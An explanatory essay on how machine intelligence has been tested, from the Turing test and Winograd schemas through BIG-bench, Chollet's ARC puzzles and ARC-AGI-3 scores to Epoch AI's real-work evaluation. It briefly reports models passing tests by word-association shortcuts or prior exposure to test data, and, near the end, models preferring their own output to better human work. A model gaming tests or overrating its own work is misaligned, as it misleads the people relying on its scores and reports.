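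Gonçalves answers that Hayes and Ford mistook a thought experiment for a practical protocol, at a time when the Loebner Prize had led everyone to think of contests. Blay Whitby likewise claims, in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, that Turing was always careful to call it a game. That is not quite right, because Turing wrote in 1950 that his opponents would probably "accept our test". Gonçalves's answer defends only Turing's paper, and the complaint about con artists still applies to the contests.

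### Trophies and suitcases

In 2011 the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that needs no judge and no deception. It uses pairs of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, but anyone who knows how objects fit into containers finds the answer at once. Levesque called the pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had published a similar example in 1972. The contestant gets one sentence from each pair and chooses between two answers, so random guessing would average 50 per cent. In one study people averaged about 92 per cent.

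Levesque warned against test sentences that a program could solve by a short cut. In "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", a program needs only the fact that pills don't get pregnant to work out who "they" are. In a sentence about a racing car that passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can pick the racing car because the word "fast" is associated with racing cars in any large collection of text. Like Turing, Levesque left aside whether a machine that passed would really be thinking, and instead set a task that seemed to require common sense.

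In the first contest, in 2016, the best entry scored 58 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71 per cent in 2019. The researchers simply replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and chose the version to which the model gave a higher probability. Later that year another network reached 90 per cent after training on tens of thousands of similar problems.

These scores did not settle whether the models had common sense, because some of the sentences could still be answered without it. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that word associations gave away the answer to about one in seven of the sentences in the standard collection, and that models did much better on those. In many of the others, swapping two names should have reversed the answer, but the models often did not change theirs.

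Scoring individual sentences was also too generous. A program that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both sentences of a pair, so it gets half the sentences right but never a whole pair. A program that gets 90 per cent of the sentences right may get only 80 per cent of the pairs right, if each mistake falls in a different pair. In 2022 a group that included two of Levesque's collaborators on the challenge declared it defeated but still considered common sense an unsolved problem.

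### Beyond the Imitation Game

That same year, some 450 researchers released BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks, in a paper titled *Beyond the Imitation Game*. They wanted to learn more about language models than whether people could tell them from humans. One task was to name a film from a row of emoji. In the paper's example, a girl followed by three fish, the smallest model gave a rambling answer about being a fan. Several larger models answered "the emoji movie", and only the largest, with 128 billion adjustable numbers, correctly answered *Finding Nemo*.

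Tasks as different as chess and film titles need a common scale. The designers of each task therefore named a low score, usually what guessing would give, and a high score for excellent performance. The scaled score is

100 × (score − low) / (high − low).

On a task with four choices, guessing gives 25 per cent, so a model that gets 40 per cent right has a scaled score of 100 × 15/75 = 20. In 2022 no model's average across the tasks reached 20.

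On some tasks, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit sum and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole sum right about 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per digit this rises to 33 per cent, and at 90 per cent to 59 per cent. A steady improvement in the model can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

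BIG-bench's designers also put a unique string of characters in every file so that developers could keep the tasks out of their training data. OpenAI found in 2023 that parts of the benchmark had got into GPT-4's training data anyway, and left BIG-bench out of the model's reported results. The tasks also soon became too easy. In late 2022 other researchers selected 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater. When they had models write out their reasoning, the best one beat that average on 17. By early 2025 a team at Google had replaced all 23 with harder versions.

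Turing replaced the word "think" with a single task, the imitation game. BIG-bench has 204 tasks, which do not stand in for any single word. Having so many tasks makes it harder to pass with one trick. But two models with the same average score can be good at quite different things, so a user cannot tell from the average alone which of them to trust with a particular job.

### Skill and what it costs to acquire

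François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that adding tasks would not help, because they would all measure skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy as much skill as they like at any one task with built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For each task a system masters, the core of his formula is

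difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two players start with the same 10 units of prior knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after 10 more units of experience and the other after 990. They would get the same mark on a test of skill, but the first learned 50 times as efficiently, because its prior knowledge and experience total 20 units and the other's total 1,000.

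Unlike Turing, who refused to define thinking, Chollet defined intelligence, but he still needed a substitute task because his formula can't be computed in general. It measures knowledge by the length of the shortest program that would produce a result, and no program can find that length in every case. His test, ARC, instead tries to hold prior knowledge and experience, the formula's denominator, constant. Every test-taker gets a few demonstrations of a new puzzle, and the puzzles are meant to require only what young children know about objects, counting, shapes and goals.

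In this invented example, simpler than most real ones, each digit is a colour, 0 is an empty square, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 300 / 000 / 050 | 000 / 000 / 350 |
| Demonstration 2 | 007 / 020 / 000 | 000 / 000 / 027 |
| Test | 400 / 006 / 100 | ? |

Coloured squares fall to the bottom. In the test, the 4 lands on top of the 1, giving the answer 000 / 400 / 106. This did not happen in either demonstration. A system gets two attempts, and an answer with one wrong square earns nothing.

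ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet helped to start, now runs the tests. It released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. But between two and ten people tried each one, so this does not mean that a typical person could solve them all.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games in March 2026. The player is told which actions are available but not what they do or how to win. In one game, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players have to find out how the world works by acting in it, which puts them at Pearl's second level.

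The score compares the number of actions a machine needs to finish a level with the number people needed. The rules published at the launch square this ratio, so a machine that takes 40 actions where people took 20 gets a quarter of the marks. Turing's game also had a human baseline, the man who tries to pass for a woman.

The table gives some of the scores. In the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next, while in the adapted setup it also keeps its hidden reasoning.

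| Date reported | Test | System | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | – |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | – |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best models | Under 1% | – |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
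| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Small systems improved as well. Entries to the foundation's ARC-AGI-2 competition have to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard, using an openly available language model that wrote and tested a program for each puzzle.

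TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the two scores came from different setups. When both models used the same setup, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapted one seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people remember why they made their last move.

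With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and admits it was wrong.

The comparison is incomplete by Chollet's own formula, though, because counting actions measures experience inside the game and leaves out everything the model learned in training. The foundation replies that the games are new, so earlier training should be of little direct use. People also bring decades of experience to a game. Nobody has measured the prior experience of either the model or the people, so the results show that the model learns a new game in fewer moves than most people, but not that it is more intelligent in Chollet's full sense.

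### The AI effect and the opposite mistake

Each time machines have mastered a test, many people have decided that it did not require intelligence after all, a pattern known as the AI effect. Hayes and Ford recall that Pascal's calculating machine astonished the scholars of Europe, who thought of arithmetic as an intellectual gift. They also quote Larry Tesler's suggestion that AI is the part of computer science "where things don't work properly yet". Gonçalves calls the AI effect, which leads people to see too little in a machine, the counterpart of the ELIZA effect, which leads them to see too much.

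Another possible explanation is that a machine could pass the test without having the ability. We can often tell which explanation is right by asking what else the ability should let a machine do. Someone who understands the sentence about the trophy can also answer when two names swap places. The models of 2019 often could not, so critics had good reason to discount their scores. A critic who can't point to such a failure, and objects only that a machine did it, is showing the AI effect.

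The ARC scores are a mixed case, partly because models may already be familiar with this kind of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the puzzles' usual colours in its reasoning, although its instructions contained only digits and did not mention ARC. Its training had evidently included similar puzzles, and Chollet wanted to control for that sort of experience. In the 2026 competition, a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. A system that small has little general knowledge, so a specialised system must be able to solve a good part of the test.

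A machine can also fail a test of an ability it has. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with no change to the model itself, once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Turing had allowed for this when he said that a machine might think and still lose his game.

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove human-level general intelligence, and it says the same now. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive but expected trouble with open-ended work. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, on inventing ideas instead of applying known ones. It announced the limits of the third test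 before any machine had passed it, which weakens the possible objection that the planned test is just an example of the AI effect.

### Scores and real work

Some recent benchmarks use paid work instead of puzzles. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of these for the research group Epoch AI. They expected scores to rise with real usefulness, but thought even high scores would not mean a machine could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

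On 17 November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a test of six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

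This is one employer's opinion of work it knows well, and other employers might have lower standards. The gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark scores is harder to dismiss, because Epoch held both to the same standard. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. ARC-AGI-3 is unlikely to reveal a habit of settling for a first attempt, because players can see when they have finished a level, whereas researchers have to decide when an answer is good enough. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make that decision harder.
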